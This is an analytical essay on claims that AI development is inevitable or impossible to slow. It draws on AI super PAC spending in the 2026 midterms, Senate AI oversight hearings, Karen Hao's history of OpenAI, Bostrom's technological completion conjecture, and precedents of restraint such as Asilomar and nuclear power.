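The US congressional elections of November 2026 show how hard the answer can be to interpret. Leading the Future, which favours light federal regulation, is a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, which wants stricter rules and is partly funded by the AI company Anthropic, spent more than $63 million by its own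 count. An earlier CNBC tally, relayed by UA.News, of spending on federal candidates reported by 20 October came to about $34 million for Leading the Future and $39 million for groups seeking stronger safeguards. Leading the Future still had plenty of money in reserve, having raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 alone by its own accounting, as HR NEWS (2026) reports in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*.

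Less of the money went to fighting regulation than the totals suggest. NDTV Profit notes that Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, many of whom had little record on AI. Its clearest effort against regulation was a campaign of about $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and lost a Democratic primary in June. Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

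An investor could spend a great deal to avoid fifty sets of state rules while believing that none of them would delay AI, because rules may decide who wins without changing the overall pace. A law that only large companies can afford to obey helps large companies, and a strict American law might move business to other countries while AI advanced just as fast worldwide. The public aims of the two sides are compatible with this explanation. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that a key dispute is whether a single national system should override state laws. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* quotes a statement in which one of the network's strategists spoke of America's chance to "continue leading the world in AI", which is a hope about who will be ahead.

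Spending also doesn't show that the donors thought a slowdown was likely. If strict rules would cost them, say, $50 billion, a $54 million campaign would pay for itself by reducing the chance of those rules by just over a tenth of a percentage point. A cut in spending is just as hard to interpret. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that AI super PACs changed tactics in the face of a bipartisan backlash, which is not evidence of whether they thought laws could slow AI.

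The spending would contradict an inevitability claim only if the same person had said that laws could not slow AI and had spent the money because he feared they would. The election figures don't establish either point about any particular donor, but they do show that some very well-informed people think regulation affects something they care about.

Campaigning for a slowdown can also be misleading evidence of what a speaker believes. The psychologist Gary Marcus, another witness at the May 2023 hearing, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. When Senator Cory Booker said that nobody was going to pause, Marcus agreed and explained that he had signed to draw attention to the problems. Anyone applying the conduct test to his signature would have wrongly inferred that he thought a pause was achievable.

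### Six Senate hearings

That hearing was the first of six on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach studied all six, which included 21 witnesses and about fifteen hours of testimony. She classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, then sorted passages of their testimony by theme. Industry representatives repeatedly expressed three beliefs, which senators took up: that AI has tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies building it serve the national interest. She concludes that industry representatives describe AI as inevitable but also as so fragile that anything beyond very permissive regulation would make it stagnate.

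The study gives representative quotations but does not count how often each theme occurred, so it shows that a belief was present but not how common it was. It is also unclear how far industry dominated the hearings, because Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses and places eight of them in the technology industry alone. Her three main examples of the belief in inevitability are worth checking against the full transcripts.

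William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip company NVIDIA, said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because algorithms are public and anyone can send software across the world. Leach cites this as an example of the industry's argument that limiting the spread of AI is neither possible nor desirable. But Dally draws a different conclusion in his written *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA* (2023). He says that because the genie is out of the bottle and no nation or company controls a "chokepoint" in AI development, rules for safe AI will need the participation of every major power.

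The conclusion test therefore suggests that Dally was making an impossibility claim only about countries acting alone. His recommendation makes sense only if no country can make AI safe by itself but all of them together can. He also accepted licensing for AI services in high-risk sectors, comparing it to licensing in medicine, aviation and banking. Leach's "not desirable" goes beyond the words she quotes, though she is right that he thought nobody could recall what was already public, and he did want regulators to avoid suppressing innovation.

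NVIDIA's conduct gives some reason to suspect that Dally was insincere. In a statement on the Senate Banking Committee's website, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of lobbying to kill the GAIN AI Act, a bipartisan bill that would give American buyers priority for advanced chips. If other suppliers could easily replace NVIDIA's chips, as Dally suggested, the bill would do little to slow AI abroad. But NVIDIA could still lose a lot of sales, so even if Warren is right, the lobbying doesn't show that Dally was insincere. Whether he was correct is a separate question. Two months before he testified, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the same subcommittee that there were substantially more bottlenecks in chips than in software, according to the U.S. Senate transcript.

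**Cory Booker** used the same metaphor in May 2023, saying there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle" and no way to stop AI moving forward. Leach quotes the genie remark. In the U.S. Senate transcript, Booker goes directly from it to asking how Congress should form an agency to regulate AI. He had just offered a precedent of his own, the several federal agencies that regulate cars. So Booker thought Congress could direct AI even though nobody could stop it. Marcus replied that there were "more genies yet to come, from more bottles", meaning that people could still decide not to build some kinds of system, such as machines that improve themselves. That shifts the discussion from AI in general to systems that don't yet exist.

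Later in the hearing Booker said flatly that there would be no pause, because no enforcement body could impose one. This is a soft constraint, and he had spent part of the afternoon discussing how to create such a body. But he had also said that AI was "exploding" globally, and an American agency could not enforce a pause in other countries.

**Richard Blumenthal**, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in July 2023, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Leach infers that he thought legislation to slow AI or meaningfully shape it would not happen. That is a fair reading of his view of a pause, but it is wrong about his view of shaping AI. At the same hearing he called for "a cop on the AI beat". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025) records that he opened the next hearing by presenting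 a framework that would require companies developing high-risk AI to have a licence and be overseen by an independent body. He added, "Make no mistake, there will be regulation."

Leach also describes a pause as something Blumenthal "sees impossible", but Blumenthal's words in July were a prediction. In May he had argued against a pause because adversaries were moving ahead and because he would be "very, very worried" about a flat stop. Both reasons belong to the prohibitive-cost reading. The first is a forecast of what others will refuse to do, and the second is a judgement about the danger of stopping while they continue.

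Leach's more general finding is that the industry presents AI as both unstoppable and easily stifled. These descriptions contradict each other only if one person applies both to the same outcome. Altman told the May hearing that regulation could "slow down American industry" in such a way that China or someone else makes faster progress. Fortune (2025) reports that two years later he again told senators that ill-considered rules must not slow American AI. He could consistently think that American companies are easy to hold back and that AI worldwide is not. Leach notes that Altman never explicitly called AI inevitable, but says he assumes it in his testimony. Some of her evidence that the industry presents AI as easily stifled also comes from other witnesses, such as Montgomery, who wanted rules for particular uses so that Congress would not hinder innovation.

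The comparison is still useful because anyone who warns that a law would slow AI has admitted that lawmakers can slow at least some AI development. That rules out the broadest version of the impossibility reading, and we can then ask how much of the world's AI development the law would cover.

### Determinism in three manifestos

Inevitability claims also come from people who fear AI and from people who oppose the companies building it. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in favour of faster technological growth. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) studies how AI harms marginalised communities. The paper examines the future each text describes,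 its views of society and science, and how much room it leaves for people to affect the course of AI.

They found determinism in all three. In their account, MIRI treats catastrophe as virtually certain without a global halt. Andreessen rejects technological determinism in theory but treats free markets and innovation as the only route to prosperity. DAIR criticises deterministic stories about technology but expects AI to entrench inequalities unless communities organise against it.

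Oldenburg and Papyshev say that each camp sees the future as predetermined if "left unchecked or unaltered by their prescribed interventions", so none of them is claiming that it will happen whatever people do. On the conclusion test, MIRI can't be relying on the impossibility reading, because it recommends an international halt. DAIR defends the right to refuse to build harmful systems, which assumes that refusal can achieve something. Andreessen's hostility to regulators makes little sense unless he thinks they can obstruct AI development.

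The finding is partly right. If MIRI holds that *only* a global halt would prevent catastrophe, it is claiming that catastrophe is inevitable under every other policy. Andreessen makes a similar claim if he thinks that no planned economy could produce prosperity, as does DAIR if it thinks that nothing short of restructuring research would prevent AI from deepening inequality. Such claims can be challenged in the ordinary way, by finding another policy that would work. But the comparison is weak evidence of how common they are, because it uses a single text for each camp and its discussion of determinism relies on summary, with hardly any quotation.

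### Shifts between readings

When a speaker shifts between readings, the defence and the conclusion don't match. Suppose a chief executive argues that new safety rules would make his company lose its lead, and concludes that parliament would be wasting its time if it passed them. His defence is about the harm to his company, but his conclusion requires that the rules have no effect, in which case they could hardly make it lose its lead.

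Another common shift is from "nobody can stop it" to "so we should embrace it". In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, a study of 14 texts by leading AI executives, Pérez-Urbina (2025) distinguishes technological determinism from a doctrine that extends it by claiming that change driven by technology is progress. He finds that the dominant narrative among the doctrine's supporters combines utopian promises with claims of inevitable progress, although the executives vary widely. Combining them isn't a mistake in itself, because an executive may give separate reasons for thinking AI is unstoppable and for thinking it is good. She makes the shift only if she argues that AI is good because it is unstoppable.

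It is easy to accuse people of this unfairly, especially by putting together remarks from different occasions. A fair accusation takes four steps:

1. Quote the defence and the conclusion from the same speaker, with enough context to show that she meant one to support the other.
2. Complete both statements, including the outcome and the actors. If she defends a claim about one company and draws a conclusion about all governments, she has changed the actors. That is also a mistake, but she may have kept to one reading throughout.
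3. Write down the premise that would connect them.
4. Check whether she accepts that premise and argues for it elsewhere. If she does, there is no shift, and the disagreement is about whether the premise is true.

The chief executive might pass the fourth step. If he has argued elsewhere that foreign companies would build the same systems by the same date, he has a reason to think the rules would not slow AI, and his complaint about losing his lead is separate. The charge that the AI industry contradicts itself about fragility fails the first step because it combines statements from several people.

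Interpreters can also introduce a shift in meaning that the speaker never made. Blumenthal predicted that a pause would not happen, then proposed licences. His position looks inconsistent only if someone reads "will not" as "cannot".

### When a speaker holds two readings

Someone who says "you can't stop AI, and you shouldn't want to" can reasonably hold both readings at once. Even "it's impossible, and it would cost too much" can be reasonable, although the two readings contradict each other, because the speaker may mean that stopping AI is impossible and that, even if she is wrong about this, it would cost too much. Lawyers often argue this way. A defendant can say that he never borrowed the money, and that if he did, he paid it back.

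In such cases it is better to answer both arguments than to insist that the speaker choose one, because refuting one does not refute the other. A critic who refutes only the impossibility claim has not shown that slowing AI would be worthwhile. If there is time to answer only one argument, it should be the one the recommendation depends on. The critic can identify it by asking the speaker whether she would change her recommendation if that argument failed.

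Sometimes a single proposal can address both a prediction and a fear. Blumenthal predicted that other countries would not pause, and he feared what would happen if America paused without them. A pause that every leading state joined, with inspections, would remove much of the basis for his fear, and credibly offering one might change his prediction. Such a pause would not answer Altman's objection, because he would still want to know what happens after the six months.

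## Arguing that the course of AI is the product of choices

A critic who knows what her opponent means by "inevitable" still needs an argument that things could go differently. The usual one is a denaturalization argument. Written out in full, it has five steps:

1. People take X as given.
2. X depends on choices or arrangements that we can identify.
3. Those choices or arrangements could be different.
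4. So X could be different.
5. So people may judge X, and perhaps change it.

Building ever larger general-purpose models in a few private companies depends on investors who are willing to pay for it, and they could put their money into something else. AI development could therefore take another form, though many people equate it with this practice. We can ask whether its present form is a good one.

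The first four steps are factual: they concern what people believe, what depends on what, and what is possible. Only the last step involves values, and even there the conclusion is that people may judge X, not that X is bad. Of Hacking's three theses, the first (X need not be as it is) is factual and the second (X is bad) is evaluative. The third (we would be better off without X) is both, because it also depends on what would replace X. Someone might think the companies are behaving badly and still want them to carry on, if she expects armies to take over the work once they stop.

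Critics don't have to accept all three theses. Hacking distinguishes six grades of commitment. A historical constructionist describes how X came about and may have no opinion on whether it is good. An ironic one thinks that X could have been quite different but that we are stuck with it for now. A reformist doesn't yet know how to live without X but wants to improve it, and an unmasker exposes the function X serves. A rebellious constructionist thinks we would be better off without X, and a revolutionary one tries to change the world accordingly. An engineer is an ironic constructionist if she regards the race to build AI as an avoidable accident but helps build it because she sees no way out.

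The fourth step needs care because X might have happened anyway. Suppose a guest takes a taxi to a party five minutes' walk from her home. The drivers could have been on strike that evening, but then she would have walked. Her arrival depended on the taxi only in the sense that she came by taxi. For the argument to work, "depends" has to mean that X would not have happened, or would have been different, without the choices in question. Listing the choices people made is not enough to show this.

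### What counts as an advance

Haslanger calls one project of this kind debunking and defines it as "challenging the purported truth conditions for the application of a concept" (quoted in Middlebury's *The Debunking Project and Feminism in Metaphysics*, 2015). People think a word applies to certain things because of a natural feature they share, and the debunker argues that it really applies because of a social one. Haslanger's best-known example is her definition of a woman as someone whom others subordinate because they take her bodily features as signs of a female role in reproduction. Marques's *The Relevance of Causal Social Construction* (2017) reports the philosopher Jennifer Saul's objection that many people consider themselves women without considering themselves subordinated. Saul adds that a definition so far from ordinary usage may make it harder to persuade people that change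 is needed.

People often use the phrase "more advanced AI" as though every system had a place on a single natural scale. One could argue that a system counts as more advanced because companies and investors have settled on tests of general ability. By that standard, a small program that helps people learn a dying language is not an advance, however well it works. If this argument is right, anyone who says that AI must advance has already chosen what to count as an advance. But the tests still measure something, since a system that writes working software can do so whatever we call it. Showing that "advanced" reflects a choice also doesn't give anyone a way to slow AI development.

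### Histories of resistance

A critic can support the second step by tracing X's history, showing that X depends on what people are doing now, exposing the interests behind it, or pointing to an alternative that works.

History is the most common of these. Epstein (2010), in *History and the Critique of Social Concepts*, presents a dilemma for people who use it. Suppose prison officials adopted a rehabilitation method for its public relations value. If the method doesn't harm prisoners today, its origin is irrelevant. If it does, a critic could have found that out by looking at the prisons. Epstein still allows history some uses. It can test claims about the past, such as the claim that researchers tried every other approach to AI and only this one worked. It can also make a familiar practice look strange enough for us to consider alternatives, although he thinks a study of another culture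 or a thought experiment may do this just as well.

Lorenzini (2020), in *On possibilising genealogy*, argues that history can also suggest that we could live or act differently. A genealogy is an account of how a belief or practice came about. Philosophers usually say that it either vindicates the practice or unmasks it by revealing an accidental or ugly origin. Lorenzini finds another kind in the work of Michel Foucault, which recovers the people who resisted. For example, Foucault's account of how the French state built its apparatus of repression gives half a lecture course to the Nu-pieds, who rebelled in Normandy in 1639. Such people show that resistance was possible, which Lorenzini takes to suggest that it is still possible now.

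How much this suggests depends on what the resisters achieved. Lorenzini grants that not all of them were organised or effective, and an unsuccessful rebellion shows only that people can rebel. OpenAI's history includes a similar case. According to Big Think, Altman's brief removal as chief executive in November 2023 came out of a split among the company's leaders. His side held that only a for-profit company could raise enough money to build artificial general intelligence, while the other side thought that private capital would get in the way of the technology's intended purpose. People with real power over the company's direction disagreed about it, which is good evidence that it was a decision. But Altman's side won, which is some evidence of how strong the pressure for money was.

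Lorenzini also claims that these histories commit their readers to carrying on the struggle, though not in any particular way. If so, a critic could get from the facts to a reason for acting without a separate moral argument, which seems doubtful. A history of inventors who defied guilds and censors could make someone who wants faster AI feel the same commitment to his own predecessors. Lorenzini considers a more extreme case, in which neo-Nazis write a history of their defeated heroes, and rules it out because it assumes a fixed "we" that excludes everyone else. That is a good reason to reject their history, but it is a moral reason that doesn't come from the history itself.

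### What would stop if people stopped

Evidence about the present is often more useful. The philosopher Esa Díaz-León, whose 2015 article Marques quotes and criticises, uses Haslanger's distinction between two ways society can construct something. Society constructs a thing causally if social factors produced the features in question. Some feminists claim, for example, that long-standing customs about food and exercise caused part of the difference in height between men and women, but a tall man would still be tall on a desert island. Society constructs a thing constitutively if we can't say what the thing is without mentioning social factors. A man is a husband only because marriage exists, so if a state abolished marriage, it would have no husbands the next day.

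Díaz-León argues that constitutive construction matters more for social change, because changing a practice immediately changes whatever the practice constitutes. In her terms, a trained AI model is only causally constructed. It is a file of numbers that people caused to exist, and copies would still run if every AI company closed. The pace of development, however, consists of what companies do this year, such as how many researchers they employ and how many chips they run. Doing much less of this would itself be a slowdown. The argument from choices is therefore much stronger against "nobody can slow AI" than against "nobody can get rid of the AI we already have".

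Marques replies that causes matter just as much. Societies could have had many other kinds of marriage, and only their history explains why they have the kind they do. She also doubts that changing an institution is easier than dealing with its harmful effects, and quotes Machiavelli's remark that nothing is more difficult than introducing a new order of things. Her reply seems to hold for AI. A race consists of rivals racing, so it would end if they stopped, but to make them stop we need to know what keeps them going.

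In *Kinds of Social Construction*, Díaz-León distinguishes arguing that a trait is not inevitable from arguing that it is not universal. People who discuss AI often confuse the two. If companies in America and China build similar models, the practice is widespread but not necessarily inevitable, since the companies may have copied one another. Conversely, finding a country with a quite different AI industry does not show that the large American companies had a choice.

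### The decisions behind today's AI

The journalist Karen Hao makes this kind of argument about AI in *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI. She writes that nothing about the present form of AI was inevitable, and that it came from "thousands of subjective choices" by people with the power to be in the room (reprinted in Porchlight Books' *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* (2008) distinguishes accounts in which particular people do the constructing from those in which impersonal causes such as institutions do it. Hao's phrase emphasizes people. But if institutions largely determined these choices, different people in the same positions might have made much the same ones.

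Engineers built graphics chips for video games, which require many simple calculations at once, and training a neural network turned out to require the same thing. In *The inevitability fetish*, the political theorist Jodi Dean, writing as jodi7768, asks whether the development of these chips was inevitably going to lead to advances in deep learning, but leaves the question open. If nobody had cared about video games, researchers would have needed to find another customer to pay for such chips, which might have taken years. But there would have been a reason to design them as soon as anyone saw the value of large neural networks, so the demand for video games probably affected when deep learning advanced more than whether it did.

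The decision to build ever larger models is a better example of a choice. Hao tells Kimball in an interview that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose to pursue "scale at all costs". IBM's *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’* summarises her view of why OpenAI did so. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, believed that a large enough network with enough data would develop humanlike intelligence, while Altman saw scaling as the fastest way to dominate the field. On this account, the leaders shared a belief system and were not simply following a technical result. But a belief held on faith can still be correct. OpenAI's leaders chose to bet on size, but anyone who made the same bet would have found that larger models were more capable.

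This bet needed a great deal of private money. Wink (2025) reports that a Chinese researcher told Hao that nobody outside Silicon Valley would have received more than a billion dollars without a clear purpose. If that is true, it undermines Altman's argument that Google or China would have pursued superintelligence if OpenAI hadn't, at least for the years when OpenAI had little to show investors. But this is one researcher's opinion, and it doesn't apply to Google, which is in Silicon Valley. It also became less relevant after ChatGPT attracted millions of users, because investors everywhere then had a reason to fund similar systems.

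Companies also choose how much to publish. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without disclosing its size or training data, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the present methods are necessary. But publishing these details would help competitors catch up, so critics who want AI to slow down should be careful about calling for it. We can know that a feature of AI development is a choice without knowing whether changing it would make development faster or slower.

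Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* describes Hao's example of a working alternative, a small Indigenous-led project in New Zealand that uses AI to revive the Māori language. The project refutes the claim that useful AI can come only from giant companies. It doesn't show that many small projects could together do everything that general-purpose systems do, and investors who want those systems have no reason to accept it as a substitute. The reviewer likes Hao's book but finds its roadmap for change "a little rudimentary".

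Dean focuses mainly on the interests behind claims of inevitability. She argues that these claims are essential to raising funds, since investors would otherwise hesitate to put billions into a technology whose uses nobody has yet worked out. She also distinguishes three "shadings" of inevitability that people run together: you can't stop AI, you should not stop it, and you should build and extend it as fast as you can. The first claims that stopping AI is impossible, while the second could rest on what would be lost by stopping it or on an appeal to nature. She illustrates the shift between these readings by comparing AI with death. Nobody can stop death altogether, she points out, but only a monster would conclude that we should spread it as quickly as possible.

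Towards the end of the essay, Dean suggests that the ideology may rest on a belief about human nature, that the strong will always pursue more strength. She does not make entirely clear how far she accepts this belief. She says that technology has no logic apart from human political relations, but also that we are in the world of Hobbes and Nietzsche. If she means that powerful people will always build whatever makes them more powerful, she has replaced an inevitability based on technology with one based on human nature.

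### Whether another route would have led to the same place

Even if Hao is right about every decision, a defender of inevitability can reply that these decisions affected only how and when AI developed. On this view, someone else would have found that large networks work, perhaps five years later and in a university, and we would have ended up with much the same machines.

In IE University's *How AI Companies Became Empires*, Hao compares developing AI to crossing a forest. One path bulldozes straight through and another winds around the trees, but both reach the other side. If the comparison holds, her argument supports directing AI much more than stopping it. She could fairly answer that this was her point, since she objects to the bulldozing.

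Dean tries to show that technologies can disappear altogether by listing several that did, including video recorders and Concorde. Video recorders vanished because people found better ways to watch films at home, so only the device was contingent, not what it did for people. But when Concorde stopped flying in 2003, passengers lost supersonic travel, and no airline has brought it back. Someone who thinks AI could have gone differently needs to say which of these cases it resembles. If it resembles the video recorder, then without OpenAI, other companies using other methods would still have built machines that write and reason before long.

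The reply that someone else would have done the same thing is, like other inevitability claims, strongest when the outcome is described loosely and the period is long. Somebody would surely have tried training a very large network eventually, but perhaps ten years later, under public ownership or with stricter rules about data. Whether several inventors tend to reach the same invention at about the same time bears directly on the impossibility reading. But even if they reliably do, the ownership, the methods and perhaps a decade of delay would still be open to choice.

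### Three gaps in the argument

The argument often fails because a critic moves from "X could have been otherwise" to "we can change X now". Which side of the road a country drives on is almost entirely arbitrary, but no driver can change it by setting an example, because roads, cars and habits have all come to depend on it. This is lock-in, where people adopt something for minor or accidental reasons and then find it hard to abandon because so much else has been built around it. Hacking's example is anorexia, which flourishes only in some places and at some times. It must therefore be partly a social product, but knowing this does not help the young women who suffer from it.

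AI companies may have locked themselves in by buying chips, building data centres and training engineers that all suit one method. A reader's comment below Dean's essay points out that people already share AI models freely and run them on their own computers. That is harder to undo, because nobody can recall every copy. But someone still has to develop new and more capable models, and lock-in can usually be undone at some expense. Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967 took years of preparation and a government that could make everyone switch on the same morning.

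A critic may also wrongly assume that whatever depends on people is fragile. Armies would disappear if people stopped paying for them and joining them, yet nearly every state has one. Kings, elected governments and revolutionaries have all kept armies, mostly because their neighbours did. On the plot that Mallon borrows from biology, the line for armies would be almost flat, even though armies always depend on people. It would not be completely flat, because Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948. AI development might be similar, with each company and state continuing because the others do. To show that it is fragile, a critic would have to find the conditions under which people would stop. The thousands of choices that Hao points to don't help with this if most of them would have come out the same way under the same pressures.

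Finally, a critic may think a claim is refuted because the person making it has a motive to make it. A roofer who says your roof leaks will profit if you believe him, but the roof may still leak. Rejecting his claim because of its source would be the genetic fallacy, which Epstein, following the philosopher Wesley Salmon, describes as treating facts about how a statement arose as automatically relevant to whether it is true. Dean may be right that AI companies need investors to believe AI is inevitable, but they would need this whether or not it was, so the need isn't evidence either way.

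A motive does matter when we have to take someone's word. Salmon allows that how people arrive at a claim can be relevant if it affects how likely the claim is to be true. If an executive says that private results show his next model will transform the economy, and nobody else can see them, his interest in raising money is a good reason to doubt him, but it is a poor reason to doubt a published measurement that others have repeated. Critics have interests too. Hao has a book to sell and Dean has long opposed capitalism, but we can't tell from either fact whether OpenAI had a choice.

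How much a sound argument from choices achieves depends on the reading it has to answer:

| Reading | What the argument can achieve | What it leaves to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Impossibility | Refutes the claim if it identifies a choice that is still open to the people in question and would change the outcome | Whether another route would lead to the same outcome by the same date |
| Prohibitive cost | Shows that some of the cost comes from arrangements people could change, such as competition between companies | What changing them would cost, and whether anyone will pay it |
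| Natural is good | Removes the premise that AI's advance is natural, if "natural" means independent of human choices | Whether it is natural in some other sense, and whether that would make it right |

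## Testing the claim that slowing AI is impossible

The best arguments that slowing AI is impossible are that whatever can be built tends to get built, that several people often make the same discovery independently, that nobody can take back published knowledge, and that any given capability gets cheaper over time. These are good reasons to think that machines will eventually match people at most mental work, but much weaker reasons to think that nobody could delay such machines by five or ten years.

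### The technological completion conjecture

The conjecture that Cremer and Kemp criticised comes from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). According to this conjecture, if scientific and technological development does not "effectively cease", people will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities, though they may never use some of them.

Bostrom thinks research priorities affect when we get a capability but not whether we get it. If funders neglect one line of research, engineers may reach the same capability by another route. Or general improvements in instruments and understanding may eventually make the neglected route so easy that it takes very little effort.

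He describes two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A capability might be consistent with the laws of physics but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues in other fields. A permanent ban on advanced AI, if it held, would be an example of the second. So anyone who cites the conjecture to prove that a permanent ban must fail is assuming what they set out to prove.

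They can still appeal to Bostrom's reason for believing it, that neglected routes get easier. But when funders neglect a technology, nobody interferes with the small group that finally takes it up, whereas a government enforcing a ban is looking for that group. Bostrom's reason does show that a ban would get harder to enforce over time, because smaller and smaller groups could break it.

People often repeat the conjecture in a stronger form. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* describes it as covering every capability the laws of physics allow, while Bostrom restricts it to important basic ones. The stronger version is hard to believe. Physics presumably allows us to carve the Moon into a cube, but we have no reason to expect that anyone will ever develop the means to do it.

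Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't specify when technologies will be developed. Bostrom points out that distant events can be easier to predict than near ones. We may not know where a traveller will be after an hour but still know that she will have reached her destination after five. He also allows that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at a very different time, or a slow trickle of inventions might take its place. Someone could therefore accept the conjecture and also believe that governments could delay advanced AI by fifty years.

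### Discoveries that several people make independently

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that this is the normal pattern in science, and that someone else would soon have made many of the discoveries credited to one person.

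If Merton is right, removing one scientist or one laboratory will rarely prevent a discovery, but it may delay it. Two examples of multiple discovery suggest that the delay could range from hours to decades. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, so losing either of them would hardly have delayed it. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and other botanists arrived at them again only around 1900, about 34 years later.

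Repeated discovery doesn't guarantee rapid development either. Grace's AI Impacts essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, and various people had noticed something similar over the previous few thousand years. Yet nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year in 1930.

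A list like Ogburn and Thomas's also can't include inventions that nobody made, so it can't be used to estimate how often a possible invention fails to appear. Researchers who make the same discovery at the same time have usually read the same papers and used the same instruments, so losing access to these would delay all of them. The leading AI companies depend on the same few suppliers of advanced chips. Simultaneous discovery is a good reason to expect another company to take over if one stops, but little reason to expect a replacement if governments restrict the chips that all of them need.

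### Published knowledge and falling costs

Dally was right about the research already published when he told senators that the genie was out of the bottle. The basic design of large language models is public, and nobody can recall the copies of models people already have.

But knowing how to build a new model is not enough to build it. The physics of the atomic bomb has been public for decades, but only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are so hard to make. Large AI models also require scarce materials. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics chips at a site in Texas to train its latest flagship model. Someone without chips could not repeat this, even after reading every published paper.

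Researchers can also withhold new discoveries from publication. Grace mentions that the physicist Leo Szilárd and others arranged for journals to withhold the details of nuclear research in the 1940s so that the research would not help Germany. The journals could still record who had made a discovery first, which removed one reason to publish immediately.

The argument from falling costs is more useful than the others because we can use it to estimate when a limit on large training runs would stop holding back a given capability. As engineers find better methods, they need less computing power to reach any fixed level of capability. A few years from now, a university may be able to train a model that only a giant company can train today. The limit would therefore hold back a capability only until somebody learned how to reach it with a smaller run. We can calculate how long that would take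 for different rates of decline in the computing power required.

### What one counterexample can refute

People who say that no society has ever held back a valuable technology usually narrow the claim when someone gives a counterexample. They might say that no society has held back a technology that gives its owner a military advantage, or one that a small team can develop in secret. A case like nuclear power is relevant to the narrower claim only if it has the feature that claim specifies.

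Limiting a claim in this way is reasonable, and the limited claim may be true. But the speaker should explain why the feature makes restraint impossible, and then look for past technologies that had it. If she adds another exception each time somebody produces a counterexample, she will eventually have a claim that applies only to AI, and history will no longer support it because it covers no past cases.

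Showing that people held back some other technology removes one reason for thinking that AI can't be slowed, but it doesn't show that AI can be. That would require cases that resemble AI in the ways that affect whether a technology can be slowed, or an account of how someone would slow AI in particular.

### The record of restraint

Grace lists technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value, but whose development or use people have drastically slowed because of concerns about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. She also lists vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that she says kills 500,000 people a year worldwide. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. She concludes that people make real choices about technology,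 and that the economic forces they face are weaker than most people think.

Grace acknowledges that her list is informal. She chose the examples to show that restraint is common, so we can't use them to estimate how often people try to hold back a technology and fail. In some of her cases, research continued and only the technology's use slowed. But one counterexample is enough to refute the universal claim, and it seems very unlikely that every item on her list is a mistake.

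*Paths Untaken* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, also finds a surprisingly varied record of delay and restraint, including for technologies that seemed strategically promising and almost inevitable at the time. Maas suspects that we underestimate how often this happens, because technologies that nobody deployed are hard to study. He also warns that we may misunderstand the causes. A technology might fail to appear because people decided against it, or because it was too expensive and didn't work very well.

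**Recombinant DNA.** In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. In July 1974, a group led by Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until they better understood the risks. These included giving bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance and inserting DNA from viruses that cause tumours. Other work with DNA continued, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied with the request.

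The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with a system in which riskier experiments required stronger containment and a few remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines on this model in 1976 for the researchers it funded, then relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1978 researchers had engineered bacteria to make human insulin, which went on sale as a drug within a few years.

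Asilomar is a good example of scientists directing a technology, since they changed how they carried out dangerous experiments, but it is poor evidence that anyone could hold back a whole field for long. It also had advantages that AI lacks. Most of the scientists worked in universities, many knew one another, and little money was yet at stake.

**Nuclear power.** In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear plants to supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. Between 1978 and 2013, no company in the United States started building a reactor that it later finished. No law banned new reactors in that period, but regulators kept adding safety requirements, which made plants slower and more expensive to build, until hardly any company wanted to build one.

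Regulation was only one cause of the shortfall. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made it expensive to borrow for a project that took ten years. We should therefore count only part of the shortfall as restraint, and it is difficult to say how much.

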